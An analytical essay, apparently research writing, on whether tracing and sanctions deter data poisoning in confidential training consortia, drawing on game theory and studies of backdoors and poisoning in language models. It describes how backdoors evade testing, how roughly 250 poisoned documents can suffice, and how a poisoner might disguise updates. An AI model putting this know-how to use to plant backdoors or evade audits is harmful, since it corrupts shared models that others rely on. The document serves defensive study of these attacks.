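# Does credible attribution deter poisoning in confidential data consortia?

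## How a confidential data consortium works and how a contributor could poison it

A confidential data consortium is a group of organisations that train a shared machine-learning model on pooled data that the members cannot inspect. Banks form these groups to spot fraud that moves between banks, and drug companies form them to predict how molecules fit onto proteins. Each member holds records that would improve the model, but competition, bank secrecy or privacy law keeps it from showing them to the others. Special hardware or cryptography lets the members train and receive the model without seeing each other's data.

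A contributor, meaning a member that supplies training data, can poison the model by deliberately supplying data that makes it misbehave. The secrecy that protects honest members also hides a member who does this. One remedy is attribution, in which investigators trace a defect, once it is discovered, to the contributor whose data caused it and name that contributor. The damage may already be done by then, so attribution is appealing largely because it might deter contributors from poisoning the model if they expect to be exposed and punished.

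Gu, Jamjoom and colleagues (2018), in *Reaching Data Confidentiality and Model Accountability on the CalTrain*, and Rose, Lycklama and colleagues (2024), in *UTrace*, tested tracing in such consortia by running known attacks themselves and measuring whether their software could find the source. Nobody in those experiments had money or a reputation at stake, so the experiments did not measure whether tracing deters poisoning. Evidence on that question has to come indirectly from game theory, experiments on how people respond to the risk of being caught, and the records of contract penalties, cyber attribution and arms control.

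### The path of one contribution

CalTrain, a system that Gu and colleagues built, relies on a trusted execution environment (TEE), a hardware-protected area that runs code on data its host cannot read. Suppose one member is a hospital with a collection of scans. The members first agree on the training code and the model's design. The hospital then encrypts its scans on its own premises, with its own key, and uploads them to a training server. The server's operator now holds the encrypted scans, along with their labels, which members release for training.

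Before it hands over the key, the hospital needs to know what will happen to the scans. The server's processor supplies an attestation, a signed hardware statement of which code is running in the TEE, and the hospital compares it with the code that the members agreed on. If the two match, the hospital opens a secure channel straight into the TEE and sends the key through it. (The 2018 prototype took this step as done, because of Intel's licensing terms, so its tests did not exercise it.)

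Inside the TEE, the code checks that each batch of data came from a registered member and that nobody altered it on the way. It discards whatever fails, decrypts the rest and shuffles all the members' examples together for training. In 2018 only about 128 megabytes of protected memory were available, so CalTrain ran just the first layers of the neural network inside the TEE. The operator could see the numbers passed to the layers outside the TEE, though CalTrain is designed to prevent anyone from using them to reconstruct a scan. The hardware has since improved. The Confidential Computing Consortium (2026), an industry body, describes an unnamed group of banks that uses TEEs on both ordinary and graphics processors. In the banks' system, the cloud provider and the system administrators cannot read raw records, and only outputs approved in advance may leave: aggregated risk scores, the final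 model weights and counts of matching records.

After training, CalTrain computes a fingerprint of every training example and stores it with a link to the contributor. The fingerprint is a set of numbers meant to be useless for rebuilding the original example. Each member receives the finished model, but the other members never see the hospital's scans.

The checks establish who sent a file and that it arrived intact, and the attestation verifies the code. None of these steps tests whether the scans are poisoned, so a registered member that encrypts poisoned scans with its own key passes all of them.

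Members who use a TEE must trust the chip maker. They must also trust that attackers cannot infer secrets from side effects such as the timing of the chip's operations, a risk that Gu and colleagues set aside. Secure multi-party computation (MPC) replaces the trusted chip with cryptography that lets several parties compute a joint result without revealing their inputs. In the version that Rose and colleagues study, each data owner splits its data into shares and distributes them among a few servers, which train the model together. The data stays private as long as an attacker controls only a minority of the servers. In federated learning, each member keeps its data, trains a copy of the model locally, and sends only the resulting update to a central server, which combines the members' updates. An investigator then has even less evidence to examine, because, as Seddik, Souihi and colleagues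 (2026) point out in *The Power of Backdoor Absorption in Community Training*, such a system cannot audit what data informed a given update.

### Consortia in operation

Nine pharmaceutical companies belong to the AI Structural Biology Network. Apheris supplies the network's federated-learning software and organises the contracts. According to Apheris' *AI Structural Biology (AISB) Network*, five of the companies (AbbVie, Astex, Bristol Myers Squibb, Johnson & Johnson and Takeda) jointly trained OpenFold3, a model that predicts the shapes of proteins with drug molecules attached, on more than 20,000 private structures. The trained model beat the strongest public model tested by 10 to 11 percentage points on two measures of accuracy. In autumn 2026, AbbVie, AstraZeneca, Bristol Myers Squibb and Johnson & Johnson were working on a second project, on how tightly small molecules bind to their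 targets.

Members of the first project agreed on a common data format and quality thresholds. Apheris' *A new operational standard for industrial federation* explains that each company then validated its own data on its own premises, because central inspection was impossible. A company could join a training cycle once its computers, software installation and security approvals were ready. The published membership rules cover who takes part in a project, who controls access to the data and who owns the resulting model. They name no penalty for bad data; if one exists, it is in the contracts. Apheris runs simulated attacks on its models, but the tests it describes look for leaks of members' data, not for planted misbehaviour.

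Bank fraud detection is at an earlier stage. Swift, the cooperative that carries banks' payment messages, has tested a design that combines two of the technologies. In *Google Cloud and Swift pioneer advanced AI and federated learning tech*, Dave and Santhanagopalan (2024) describe how each bank trains Swift's anomaly detector on its own transactions and returns an update to a server inside a TEE. Swift (2025) reported on a trial that used ten million artificial transactions and involved 13 institutions, including ANZ, BNY and Intesa Sanpaolo. The joint model was twice as effective at finding known frauds as a model trained on one institution's data. A second phase was planned with real transactions. The design also includes secure aggregation, a protocol that combines the updates so that the server cannot link any of them to the bank that sent it. This protects the banks' privacy but hinders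 attribution, because the server has no record that could identify the source of a poisoned update.

Singapore has a looser arrangement. Mondo Visione's *Monetary Authority Of Singapore Collaborates With Banking Industry To Harness Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reproduces the regulator's announcement of a scam-detection trial on data from five banks. The announcement describes scrambled account numbers that only the contributing bank can recognise, access for authorised staff only, and deletion of all the data at the end. It does not mention a TEE. The trial was still running in November, when *S’pore unveils AI missions to fight financial crime, improve SME financing* (Chiang, 2026) reported that a study of the permanent system's governance would begin in early 2027. Deleting the data protects customers, but it can also destroy evidence of poisoning. Rose and colleagues designed UTrace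 to keep compact records of the training run, so that an investigation can proceed after contributors have deleted their data or left.

### What poisoned data can do

The crudest form of poisoning is general degradation, which makes the model too inaccurate to be useful. Members would probably notice, because each can test the model on its own records. A targeted error makes the model give wrong answers on a few chosen cases, such as one company's payments, and work normally otherwise. A backdoor makes the model misbehave only when an input contains a chosen trigger, such as an odd phrase or a small pattern in an image.

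Backdoors are hard to find by ordinary testing. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026), language models with a backdoor performed as well as clean ones after the final stages of training. On the main test without a trigger, they never produced the malicious output, at any model size. Searching the data for poisoned examples is also hard. *SCR* (2026), a recent detector of poisoned images, assumes a defender with full access to the training data and a small set of clean, labelled samples for comparison. A consortium could perhaps run such a detector inside its TEE, but somebody would have to supply clean samples that everyone trusts, and nobody could look at a flagged image to check whether it was poisoned.

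A small member could poison the shared model even if everyone else's data is honest, because the number of poisoned documents matters far more than their share of the training data. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 language models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), and gave the larger models proportionately more text. The poisoned documents taught a model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. At every size, 100 documents were too few but 250 were enough, even though 250 made up only 0.00016% of the largest models' training text. The team found the same pattern when they fine-tuned finished models, which means giving them a further, smaller round of training.

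The threshold varies. *SilentCall* (2026) reports 161 fine-tuning runs on a model with four billion parameters. No backdoor took hold with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even where those made up 49% of the data, but success became common from about 1,000. Here too, adding clean data did not protect against a fixed number of poisoned examples. Both studies concern language models, and I would not apply their numbers to a fraud detector or a model of protein structure. Still, each of the five drug companies contributed several thousand structures, so any of them could have supplied enough poisoned examples to pass a threshold of this size.

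### Motives

A member might poison the model to hurt a rival. Making the whole model worse would also hurt the poisoner, who receives the same model, but errors targeted at cases that the rival mostly handles would mainly hurt the rival. A member, or a corrupt employee of one, might also plant a backdoor for later use. In a shared fraud detector, the backdoor could let marked payments through at every bank that runs the model.

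The third motive is to extract other members' data. *Truth Serum* (Tramèr, Shokri and colleagues, 2022) showed that an attacker can use poisoning to make a model leak its training data. The poison makes the model's answer on some input depend on whether a particular record was in the training set. The paper's simplest example is a classifier that labels an item by majority vote among the most similar training items. The attacker submits copies of the record it wants to check for, half with the right label and half with a wrong one, and adds a near-copy with the wrong label. If another member also supplied the record, that genuine copy tips the vote to the right label. Otherwise, the near-copy tips it to the wrong one. The attacker can then find out whether another member supplied the record by querying the finished model.

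The attack also works on neural networks, though less cleanly. With eight poisoned images, 0.02% of a standard image collection, the attacker's success at recognising that a given image had been in the training set rose from 7% to 59%, at a false-positive rate of one in a thousand. MPC does not prevent this, because the attacker follows the protocol and only chooses its inputs. The attack is also hard to attribute, because UTrace starts from a wrong answer that somebody reports, and a poisoner who only wants to learn about other members' records need not cause one that anybody notices.

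### What deterrence would require

For the threat of attribution to stop a poisoner, someone must notice the defect, and an investigation must then name the contributor. Those who must act, whether the other members, a court or a regulator, must accept the finding, and a sanction must follow. The contributor must also have expected all this when it chose what data to send. Attribution is credible when contributors expect it to be accurate, accepted by those who must act on it, and followed by a sanction. If each of these four steps, from noticing the defect to imposing a sanction, had an 80% chance of succeeding once the previous one had, a poisoner would face a sanction only about 41% of the time.

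A backdoor that fires once may look like an ordinary mistake, so poisoning is hard to notice. UTrace scores how strongly each contributor's data pushed the model towards the wrong answer and identifies those above a threshold as culprits. Its accuracy varies by attack. Even a correct trace does not establish guilt. Gu and colleagues allow for the possibility that a careless member supplied mislabelled data, or that an intruder used an honest member's systems to inject poison. Rose and colleagues add that a malicious user of the model could report errors to incriminate an innocent contributor.

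I think secrecy causes the most difficulty when members have to accept an attribution. Unlike buyers in most disputes over defective goods, the accusers cannot examine the data, so the accused can deny everything. CalTrain assumes that members will hand over the suspect examples when investigators ask for them, but a guilty member has every reason to refuse unless a contract penalizes refusal. The contract must also set the sanction for poisoning, and members must know about it in advance for it to deter them.

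All of this concerns deterrence by punishment, which discourages an attack by threatening a penalty afterwards. Deterrence by denial discourages an attack by making it unlikely to succeed. One example is differential privacy, a way of training that limits how much any one person's data can affect the model. Tramèr and colleagues note that its guarantee holds even when the dataset contains poison, which weakens the motive to poison a dataset in order to extract other people's data. Further training without poison can also weaken a backdoor. Souly and colleagues saw this happen slowly, and Seddik and colleagues suppressed backdoors by combining the effect with random scheduling of trainers and checks on 10% of the training steps. In their method, however, the model's owner verifies the work of outside trainers, which is much harder when the data are hidden.

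A consortium can use a tracing tool before release to find and remove suspect data, which denies the attacker success, or after an incident to support a penalty. The difference matters most for contributors with little to fear from penalties. A state-backed member, for example, may not be deterred by a fine but still has no reason to mount an attack that will fail. Punishment deters other contributors only if the expected penalty outweighs the gain from poisoning.

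## Theory of a single poisoner: the chance of being caught and the size of the penalty

Economists treat offending as a choice. In *Crime and Punishment* (1974, first published in 1968), Becker assumes that people offend when they expect to gain more from it than from spending their time and resources on something else. An offender who escapes keeps all the income from the offence, while one who is caught loses the money equivalent of the punishment. The offender weighs these outcomes by their probabilities before acting.

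A contributor that could poison a shared model faces the same choice. Call its gain from poisoning B, the cost of the sanction S, and the chance that a poisoner incurs the sanction p. If the contributor cares only about its average result in money, poisoning is worth B − p × S. Honesty carries some risk too, because an investigation can go wrong. If an honest contributor incurs the sanction with probability f, honesty is worth −f × S. Poisoning does not pay when B − p × S is no greater than −f × S, which rearranges to

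(p − f) × S ≥ B.

*The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2005) derives the same condition for drivers who take an alcohol test that can err in either direction. Both errors weaken deterrence, because missed culprits lower the expected penalty for breaking the law and wrongful convictions raise the expected penalty for obeying it. A contributor that may lose S even if it is honest has less to lose by cheating. If honest and guilty contributors were equally likely to be accused, p would equal f, and no sanction would be large enough to deter poisoning.

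### A running example

Suppose that a backdoor in a shared fraud detector would be worth €2 million to the member that plants it. A sanction requires detection, identification and enforcement, which here includes acceptance of the finding. If the chances of these steps are 0.6, 0.5 and 0.7, each conditional on the step before, the chance of a sanction is p = 0.21. These numbers are illustrative. If f is 0.01, then p − f is 0.20 and the sanction must cost the member at least €10 million, five times the gain. The table shows how this minimum changes with the assumptions.

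| Assumption | p | f | Smallest sanction that deters | Expected loss of an honest member |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.21 | 0.01 | €10.0m | €100,000 |
| No false punishment | 0.21 | 0 | €9.5m | €0 |
| More false punishment | 0.21 | 0.05 | €12.5m | €625,000 |
| Perfect identification | 0.42 | 0.01 | €4.9m | €49,000 |
| Detection at 0.9 | 0.315 | 0.01 | €6.6m | €66,000 |
| Detection at 0.6 destroys the gain | 0.21 | 0.01 | €4.0m | €40,000 |
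| Detection at 0.9 destroys the gain | 0.315 | 0.01 | €0.66m | €6,600 |

Perfect tracing would roughly halve the sanction needed to deter a poisoner. The sanction would still have to be more than twice the poisoner's gain, because some attacks would go unnoticed and some findings would lead to no penalty.

The last column shows the expected loss that the deterrent imposes on each honest member. At the smallest sanction that works, this loss is B × f ÷ (p − f), so it rises steeply as p falls towards f. Becker showed that when offenders are indifferent to risk, a society can save on police and courts by making convictions rarer and punishments proportionally harsher. A consortium that tried this with p = 0.02 and the same f would need a sanction of €200 million. Each honest member would then face an expected loss of €2 million, as much as the poisoner stands to gain, and few organisations would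 join on those terms. Polinsky and Shavell make the related point that when people dislike risk, the wish to spare honest people, who often far outnumber offenders, can justify a much smaller fine.

In all but the last two rows of the table, the poisoner keeps the gain even if the other members discover the poisoning. In the last two rows, detection comes early enough to eliminate the gain, for instance because members test the model and withdraw it before anyone uses the backdoor. The poisoner then loses the gain even if nobody identifies it as the culprit. With a detection probability of 0.6, the poisoner gains only in the 40% of cases that go undetected, so its expected gain falls to €0.8 million and the sanction needed to deter it falls to €4 million. With a detection probability of 0.9, a sanction of about €0.66 million is enough, a tenth of what would be needed if the poisoner kept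 the gain.

The share of a poisoner's gain that detection destroys depends on the motive. If the poisoner planted a backdoor to commit fraud, closing it prevents further fraud. But a contributor that poisoned the model to learn about a rival's records keeps what it has learned, and customers who left a rival because of a faulty model may not return after the repair.

### Which mistakes belong in f

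Subtracting f is right for mistakes about the act but not for mistakes about identity. *Does Wrongful Conviction Lower Deterrence?* (Lando, 2004) draws this distinction. A speed camera that misjudges a car's speed makes a mistake about the act, and a driver who is speeding has less to lose from it than one who obeys the limit. A police officer who misreads a number plate makes a mistake about identity. Drivers can receive a stranger's fine this way whether or not they speed, so the risk cancels out when they compare speeding with obeying the limit.

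In *Wrongful Convictions Do Lower Deterrence*, Garoupa and Rizzolli (2012) reply that each mistake about identity also lets a guilty person go free. In their example, a fine of $50 and a 50% chance of conviction deter anyone who would gain less than $25. If mistakes about identity cut the chance of convicting the guilty person to 40%, the threshold drops to $20.

In a consortium, a false alarm is a mistake about the act: investigators take a careless member's mislabelled records for poison. That risk belongs in f. Misidentification, where one member takes the blame for another's poison, already lowers p through the identification rate of 0.5, and putting it into f as well would count it twice. (With several suspects the calculation changes again.)

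False accusations can weaken deterrence more than the simple condition suggests. *Judicial Errors and Crime Deterrence* (Rizzolli and Stanca, 2012) shows in theory that if people dislike risk or losses, convicting the innocent weakens deterrence more than acquitting the guilty does. False accusations can also reduce S. According to *Wrongful Convictions, Deterrence, and Stigma Dilution*, frequent wrongful convictions make a criminal record less informative and therefore less damaging. The same would presumably hold for companies if the main sanction were reputational damage within the industry.

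### Inspection games

So far the chance of detection has been a given number, but in practice somebody has to decide to look, and looking costs money. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) surveys a branch of game theory that grew out of arms-control problems in the 1960s and now also covers auditing and environmental surveillance. In these games, an inspector with limited resources faces an inspectee that may manipulate the data it reports to hide a violation.

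A small example shows why some poisoning persists. Suppose a consortium can audit a contributor's data after each training cycle for €100,000. An audit always reveals poisoning and lets the members avert €1 million of damage. The poisoner gains €2 million either way, but pays a €10 million fine to a third party if audited. If the consortium always audited, nobody would poison the model and the audits would be a waste of money, but if it never audited, poisoning would be profitable.

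In the only equilibrium, both sides randomise, and neither can gain by changing its strategy alone. The consortium audits 20% of the time, so the contributor's expected fine from poisoning the model (0.2 × €10 million) equals the €2 million it would gain. The contributor poisons the model 10% of the time, so the expected loss an audit would prevent (0.1 × €1 million) equals the audit's €100,000 cost. Doubling the fine would halve the audit rate but leave the poisoning rate at 10%, because the poisoning rate depends only on the consortium's costs and losses.

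If the consortium publicly commits to auditing slightly more than 20% of the time, and contributors believe it, poisoning loses money on average and a rational contributor stops. The consortium's expected cost per cycle also falls, from €100,000 to a little over €20,000. *Statistical Criteria for Sequential Inspector-Leadership Games* (Avenhaus and Okada, 1992) extends the idea to inspections that can raise false alarms. Under reasonable assumptions, an inspectee complies if it knows the inspector's procedure in advance.

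Deterrence also depends on the audit schedule. Von Stengel (2016) analyses an inspector with a fixed number of inspections to spread over a longer period in *Recursive inspection games*. If the inspector commits to a random schedule, the inspectee obeys the rules as long as inspections remain. A consortium that promised exactly three audits a year would therefore lose its deterrent after the third.

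Such a promise is hard to keep, because after a run of honest cycles the members will want to save the fee. Confidential hardware could help if the agreed code inside the TEE picked the audits at random and ran them. Attestation would then assure contributors that nobody could quietly skip one. The audit would still have to detect the poison, and the example's assumption that it always does is optimistic.

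### Covert security

Cryptographers have built a fixed chance of detection into the computation. Under the strict standard for MPC, malicious security, a protocol must withstand parties that break its rules in any way, which makes it slow. Aumann and Lindell proposed a weaker standard, covert security, in 2007. It allows parties to cheat but ensures that the others catch a cheat with some constant probability, called the deterrence factor, ε (Schwartzbach, 2021, *Payment Schemes from Limited Information with Applications in Distributed Computing*).

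In 2012 Asharov and Orlandi added public verifiability, which means the protocol also produces a certificate that lets an outsider check whether someone cheated. In the running example, such a certificate would make enforcement more likely, since a court or regulator would not have to take the accusers' word.

Agrawal, Gascón and colleagues (2021), in *MPC-Friendly Commitments for Publicly Verifiable Covert Security*, give a concrete case of how the fixed probability arises. Their protocol checks that a party uses the input it promised to use:

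1. The party commits to its input by sending the other party a list of short digests of it, one for each of many index numbers.
2. When the joint computation runs, the other party chooses one index at random.
3. The computation outputs the digest, at that index, of the input now in use.
4. The other party compares it with the digest on the list.

A party that has switched inputs cannot know which index will be chosen, and in the main version a mismatch exposes it just under half the time. Accepting this chance of detection instead of near-certainty makes the check 60 times faster than one built on a standard hash function, with 36 times less communication.

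Under Becker's condition, the penalty must be at least B ÷ ε, where B is the gain from cheating and ε is the chance of being caught. This assumes that nobody can forge a certificate against an honest party, so f, the chance of a false accusation, is close to zero. With ε = 0.5, a cheat worth €2 million requires a penalty of at least €4 million. If exposure also cancels the gain, the minimum is B × (1 − ε) ÷ ε, or €2 million. The consortium can secure this sum with a bond, which each member deposits in advance and forfeits if a certificate proves misconduct.

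Members may want a safety margin, so that cheating leaves the cheater worse off by some amount δ. If the cheater keeps the gain, the bond then rises to (B + δ) ÷ ε, or €6 million for a margin of €1 million. Schwartzbach, who adds deposits of this kind to a publicly verifiable protocol, proves that in any self-contained payment scheme the largest punishment must rise at least in proportion to the margin. The proof assumes that players value every outcome in money and, implicitly, that they can pay what they owe.

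None of this catches poisoned data, because covert security exposes a party that departs from the protocol, and a poisoner follows every step. For a poisoned input, ε is therefore zero. Agrawal and colleagues recall the millionaires' problem, in which rich people compare their wealth without revealing it. Cryptography can hide the figures and compare them correctly, but it cannot stop a millionaire from entering a false one.

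Proofs of correct computation have the same gap, because a proof that the servers trained the model correctly would be valid even if the data were poisoned. Bontekoe, Karastoyanova and Turkmen (2023), in *Verifiable Privacy-Preserving Computing*, compare 37 schemes that combine private computation with such proofs, and note that privacy methods alone often do not guarantee authentic data.

A larger bond would not help either, as Schwartzbach's model shows. In that model, payments depend on the signals an outsider can observe once the game is over, and they can create any desired set of incentives only if those signals reveal essentially everything that happened. If honest and poisoned inputs produce the same signals, a contributor is equally likely to lose the bond either way, which is again the case of p = f. Commitments still help with attribution, because they tie each contributor to the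 data it supplied and prevent the contributor from giving investigators a clean copy afterwards.

### Paying for honest contributions

A consortium can also try to make honesty profitable during training, without waiting to find a defect and identify who caused it. Three recent proposals do this for federated learning. All three require measuring each contributor's update separately, so a consortium that uses secure aggregation, such as the one in Swift's design, would have to build the payment rule into the protected computation.

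The simplest proposal, in *A Bayesian Incentive Mechanism for Poison-Resilient Federated Learning* (Commey, Sarpong and colleagues, 2025), is to pay for verified quality. The server tests every update on a private set of 200 clean examples. If the update's loss, a measure of its errors, is below 2.5, the server uses the update and pays the contributor 10 units. Otherwise it discards the update and pays nothing. Contributing costs 2 units, so an honest contributor earns about 8 and a poisoner whose update fails loses 2.

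The team simulated 100 contributors on two standard image collections, one of handwritten digits and one of clothing. The attackers shifted every label by one, so that a 3 became a 4. With half the contributors attacking, the model classified 96.7% of the digits correctly, compared with 43.5% under ordinary averaging. On the clothing pictures, the figures were 80.7% and 35.4%.

These results show that the filter works against a crude attack, but not that it deters attackers, because the simulated attackers kept attacking however much they lost. The proof that poisoning is never profitable includes only the payment and the cost of taking part, not any gain from the attack itself. Suppose that an honest update passes the test with probability h and a poisoned one with probability m, that the reward for passing is R, and that a poisoned update that passes is worth a further B to the attacker.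 Poisoning is then the better choice for the attacker whenever m × (R + B) exceeds h × R. If honest updates always pass and label-flipped ones pass 1% of the time, B must be more than 99 times the reward. If poisoned updates pass as often as honest ones, any gain from the attack is enough.

The threshold is also lenient. A model that assigns equal probability to each of ten classes has a cross-entropy loss of about 2.3, so the server would accept and pay for it.

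Dorner, Konstantinov and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing Honesty among Competitors in Collaborative Learning and Optimization*, do include a motive. Their contributors are rivals, and each gains when its own model improves and when the others' models get worse. In the simplest version, each contributor reports an average of its data and the server combines the reports. Each can distort its report, correct the combined result for its own distortion, and leave the others with the distorted result. Without payments, there is no equilibrium in which all distortions are finite, so cooperation breaks down.

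The remedy is a charge equal to a constant C times the squared distance between a contributor's report and the average report. The server shares out the proceeds among the other contributors, so at the honest equilibrium each contributor expects to pay nothing net. Honesty is an equilibrium if C exceeds 1 ÷ ((N − 1)² − 1), where N is the number of contributors. This threshold is 1/3 with three contributors and 1/63 with nine. The charge can be this small because each report has only a small effect on the combined result, so a contributor pays for nearly all of its distortion but inflicts only a fraction of it on rivals. In a second version, the server uses no money and instead sends a noisier result to a contributor whose report looks odd.

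For training over many rounds, the proof covers only contributors that add random noise, in amounts they choose beforehand, and only models with a simple bowl-shaped loss. The team also tested neural networks on handwritten characters and on the sentiment of tweets, with a third of the contributors adding noise. Once the charge was high enough, adding almost no noise was the most profitable choice. On the handwriting task, 90% of honest contributors paid less than 0.006 on average, in units of the model's loss, while the heaviest noise raised that loss by 0.042. On the tweets, the figures were 0.034 and 0.079.

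Contributors can have a reason to manipulate the model even if they wish each other no harm. In *Incentivizing Truthful Collaboration in Heterogeneous Federated Learning*, Chakarov, Tsoy and colleagues (2024) show that a contributor with unusual data can exaggerate its updates to make the shared model suit its own needs better. Their rule charges a contributor when its update is larger than the others' and pays it when the update is smaller, and the payments sum to zero. If everyone else is truthful, a contributor does best by being nearly truthful too. The proof covers exaggeration, added noise and some changes of direction. In tests with three contributors, one of which multiplied its updates by up to three, the rule removed the benefit of exaggerating on the handwriting and Shakespeare datasets. On the tweet dataset, exaggerating brought little benefit even without the rule.

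A backdoor that leaves accuracy intact would probably escape the quality test of Commey and colleagues, who leave backdoors to future work. Under the other two rules, the poisoner would be penalized if the backdoor made the update larger or more unusual, but the penalty depends on the size of the change, regardless of its purpose. The rewards in Dorner and colleagues' model depend only on how accurate everyone's models are, so they don't include the value of a hidden trigger.

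Chakarov and colleagues allow for any reward that changes gradually with the model's parameters, but the faster the reward can change, the higher the charge must be. A backdoor could earn a poisoner €2 million from a small change in the parameters, so the charge would have to be very high, and honest contributors with unusual data would pay at the same rate. The poisoner could also shrink the rest of its update to keep the total size normal, and the proof doesn't cover this manipulation. None of the three teams tested a backdoor.

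## Theory with several suspects: when better attribution helps and when it backfires

Becker's condition treats the chances of punishment, p and f, as fixed numbers. In a consortium with several suspects, these chances depend on whom the other members choose to blame, which depends partly on what they already think of each member. *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020) models this problem for countries that suffer cyberattacks, with several potential attackers and one defender. In a consortium, the potential attackers are the contributors, and the defender is whoever decides on sanctions, such as a committee.

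### The model

Each round has three steps:

1. Chance gives at most one contributor an opportunity to poison the model, and that contributor decides whether to take it.
2. The committee receives a signal, such as a report from a tracing tool. The signal may show nothing unusual, or it may point more or less clearly to one contributor. It can be wrong through detection failure, false alarm or misidentification.
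3. The committee decides whom to punish, if anyone.

A contributor gains B from poisoning and loses S, the sanction, if the committee punishes it. Only the ratio of B to S matters, so the model sets S to 1 and measures gains as a share of the sanction. Each contributor knows its own gain, while the others know only how likely each possible gain is.

The committee suffers a loss if someone poisons the model. It recovers y of this loss by punishing the culprit, but loses a further 1 − y if it punishes an innocent contributor. It therefore punishes a contributor only if it believes the probability of guilt is above 1 − y. If y is 1/4, for example, the committee has to be more than 75% sure.

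A contributor poisons the model if its gain, as a share of the sanction, exceeds a cutoff:

cutoff = sum over all signals of (chance of the signal if it poisons − chance if nobody does) × (chance that the committee punishes it after that signal)

This is p − f again, so the contributor's decision follows Becker's condition. As in Lando's number-plate example, the risk of being blamed for someone else's attack cancels out.

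The new element is the committee's belief, which follows Bayes' rule. Let a be the chance that contributor i poisons the model when it has the opportunity. After a given signal,

belief that i is guilty = (chance that i has the opportunity × a × chance of the signal if i poisons) ÷ (total chance of the signal)

The total includes false alarms and attacks by every other contributor, so each contributor's risk of punishment depends on how often the others attack.

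Baliga and colleagues prove that there is only one equilibrium, meaning only one combination of behaviour in which each party responds optimally to the others. Suppose there were two, and take the contributor whose attack rate rises by the largest proportion from the first to the second. In the second, that contributor would be more suspect after every alarm and would face more punishment, so it should attack less, which contradicts the assumption that its attack rate rises.

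### How one aggressive contributor emboldens the others

Suppose only two members of a consortium, North Bank and South Bank, could have planted a backdoor. The tracing tool points to the right bank 70% of the time and to the wrong one 30%. If the two banks are equally likely to cheat, a trace that points to South is right 70% of the time. If North is three times as likely to cheat as South, the same trace is right only 44% of the time (0.7 ÷ (0.7 + 3 × 0.3)). A committee that punishes only when it is at least 60% sure would punish South in the first case but not in the second.

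South has therefore become safer without doing anything, so smaller gains now make poisoning the model worthwhile. In the theory, if any one contributor becomes more aggressive, all the others attack at least as often as before, and usually more often. Kellogg Insight's *How Governments Can Better Defend Themselves Against Cyberattacks* (2018) gives Baliga's example, in which the United States tends to blame Russia for attacks of unclear origin, so China, or even France, can attack it at little risk.

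The effect comes from how suspect each contributor is relative to the others. If all contributors doubled their attack rates, each would become slightly more suspect, because false alarms would make up a smaller share of all alarms. The model therefore has no self-reinforcing crime wave, in which everyone cheats because everyone else does.

A consortium also cannot focus only on its least trusted member. If the committee assumed every attack came from North, South could poison the model without being punished.

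### Improvements that always strengthen deterrence

Baliga and colleagues identify four changes to the signal that never increase any contributor's attack rate:

- *Fewer false alarms.* Each remaining alarm is better evidence of poisoning, so the committee is more willing to act on it. An honest contributor also has less to fear. A consortium could get this benefit from a common labelling standard that makes careless errors rarer.
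- *Better detection that does not affect identification.* If the tool notices more attacks and names the right culprit as often as before, the effect on the committee's beliefs is the same as that of fewer false alarms.
- *Detection of attacks that clearly point to their source.* If a new test finds a kind of poison that only one contributor could have supplied, it increases that contributor's risk without casting doubt on other traces.
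- *Non-detection in place of misidentification.* Suppose that some of North's attacks produce a trace to South and that the committee never punishes North after such a trace. Deterrence would be stronger if the tool missed those attacks altogether. North would be no safer, and traces to South would be more reliable.

The last result is awkward for a consortium, which would still want to know about the backdoor to repair the model. The consortium could use an unreliable trace for repairs but exclude it from disciplinary decisions. The committee would have to keep to that separation, because the result assumes that the committee acts on everything it knows.

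### More detection, less identification

The model's first numerical example, originally about Iran, Israel and Saudi Arabia, shows how a tool that detects more attacks can destroy deterrence. In a consortium version, North can poison the shared model in a third of rounds, South can in another third, and nobody can in the rest. North's gain from poisoning equals the full sanction 4/5 of the time and half the sanction otherwise. South's gain is equally likely to be the full sanction or a quarter of it. The committee must be more than 75% sure before it punishes anyone, and there are no false alarms. A new tool detects all of North's attacks, but a third of them look like South's.

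| Who poisons | Tool | No alarm | Trace to North | Trace to South |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | Old | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0 |
| North | New | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| South | Old and new | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

With the old tool, North poisons the model at 4/5 of its opportunities and South at 1/2. A trace to North is right 76% of the time (16 in 21), just enough for the committee to act, and a trace to South is always right. North therefore faces a 2/3 chance of punishment, which deters it when its gain from poisoning is only half the size of the sanction. South faces a 1/3 chance, which deters it when its gain is a quarter of the sanction.

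The new tool undoes this in four steps:

1. A trace to South may now come from an attack by North. If both banks behaved as before, South would be guilty only 38% of the time (5 in 13) and North 62%, so the committee would punish neither.
2. South no longer risks punishment and poisons the model at every opportunity.
3. More of the traces to North now come from South's attacks. North's probability of guilt after such a trace drops from 76% to 62% (8 in 13), so the committee stops punishing North too.
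4. North also poisons the model at every opportunity.

The attack rates rise from 4/5 and 1/2 to 1, and the share of rounds with an attack rises from 43% to 67%. A consortium could cause a similar increase by adding a sensitive backdoor scanner and passing its findings to a tracing tool that often links them to the wrong member.

### Rare proof can weaken ordinary evidence

The second example needs only one suspect. In each round, a contributor can poison the model for a gain one-third the size of the sanction. The committee punishes if it is more than 50% sure that the contributor poisoned the model, and is indifferent at exactly 50%. The tool raises an alarm after 3/4 of poisonings, but also in 1/4 of honest rounds.

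In equilibrium, the contributor poisons the model 1/4 of the time, so half of all alarms are correct. The committee punishes after 2/3 of alarms. The contributor's risk of punishment is 1/2 if it poisons the model and 1/6 if it does not. The difference, 1/3, equals its gain from poisoning.

Now suppose investigators learn to find conclusive proof, but only in 1/4 of poisonings. Another half of poisonings still produce an ordinary alarm, and false alarms are as common as before. An ordinary alarm is now weaker evidence of guilt, because investigators would often have found proof if the contributor were guilty. If the contributor still poisoned the model 1/4 of the time, only 40% of ordinary alarms would be correct, and the committee would ignore them. Conclusive proof alone gives a 1/4 chance of punishment, which is too little to deter a gain of 1/3. The contributor therefore poisons the model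 more often, until it does so 1/3 of the time and half of ordinary alarms are correct again. The committee now punishes after only 1/3 of ordinary alarms.

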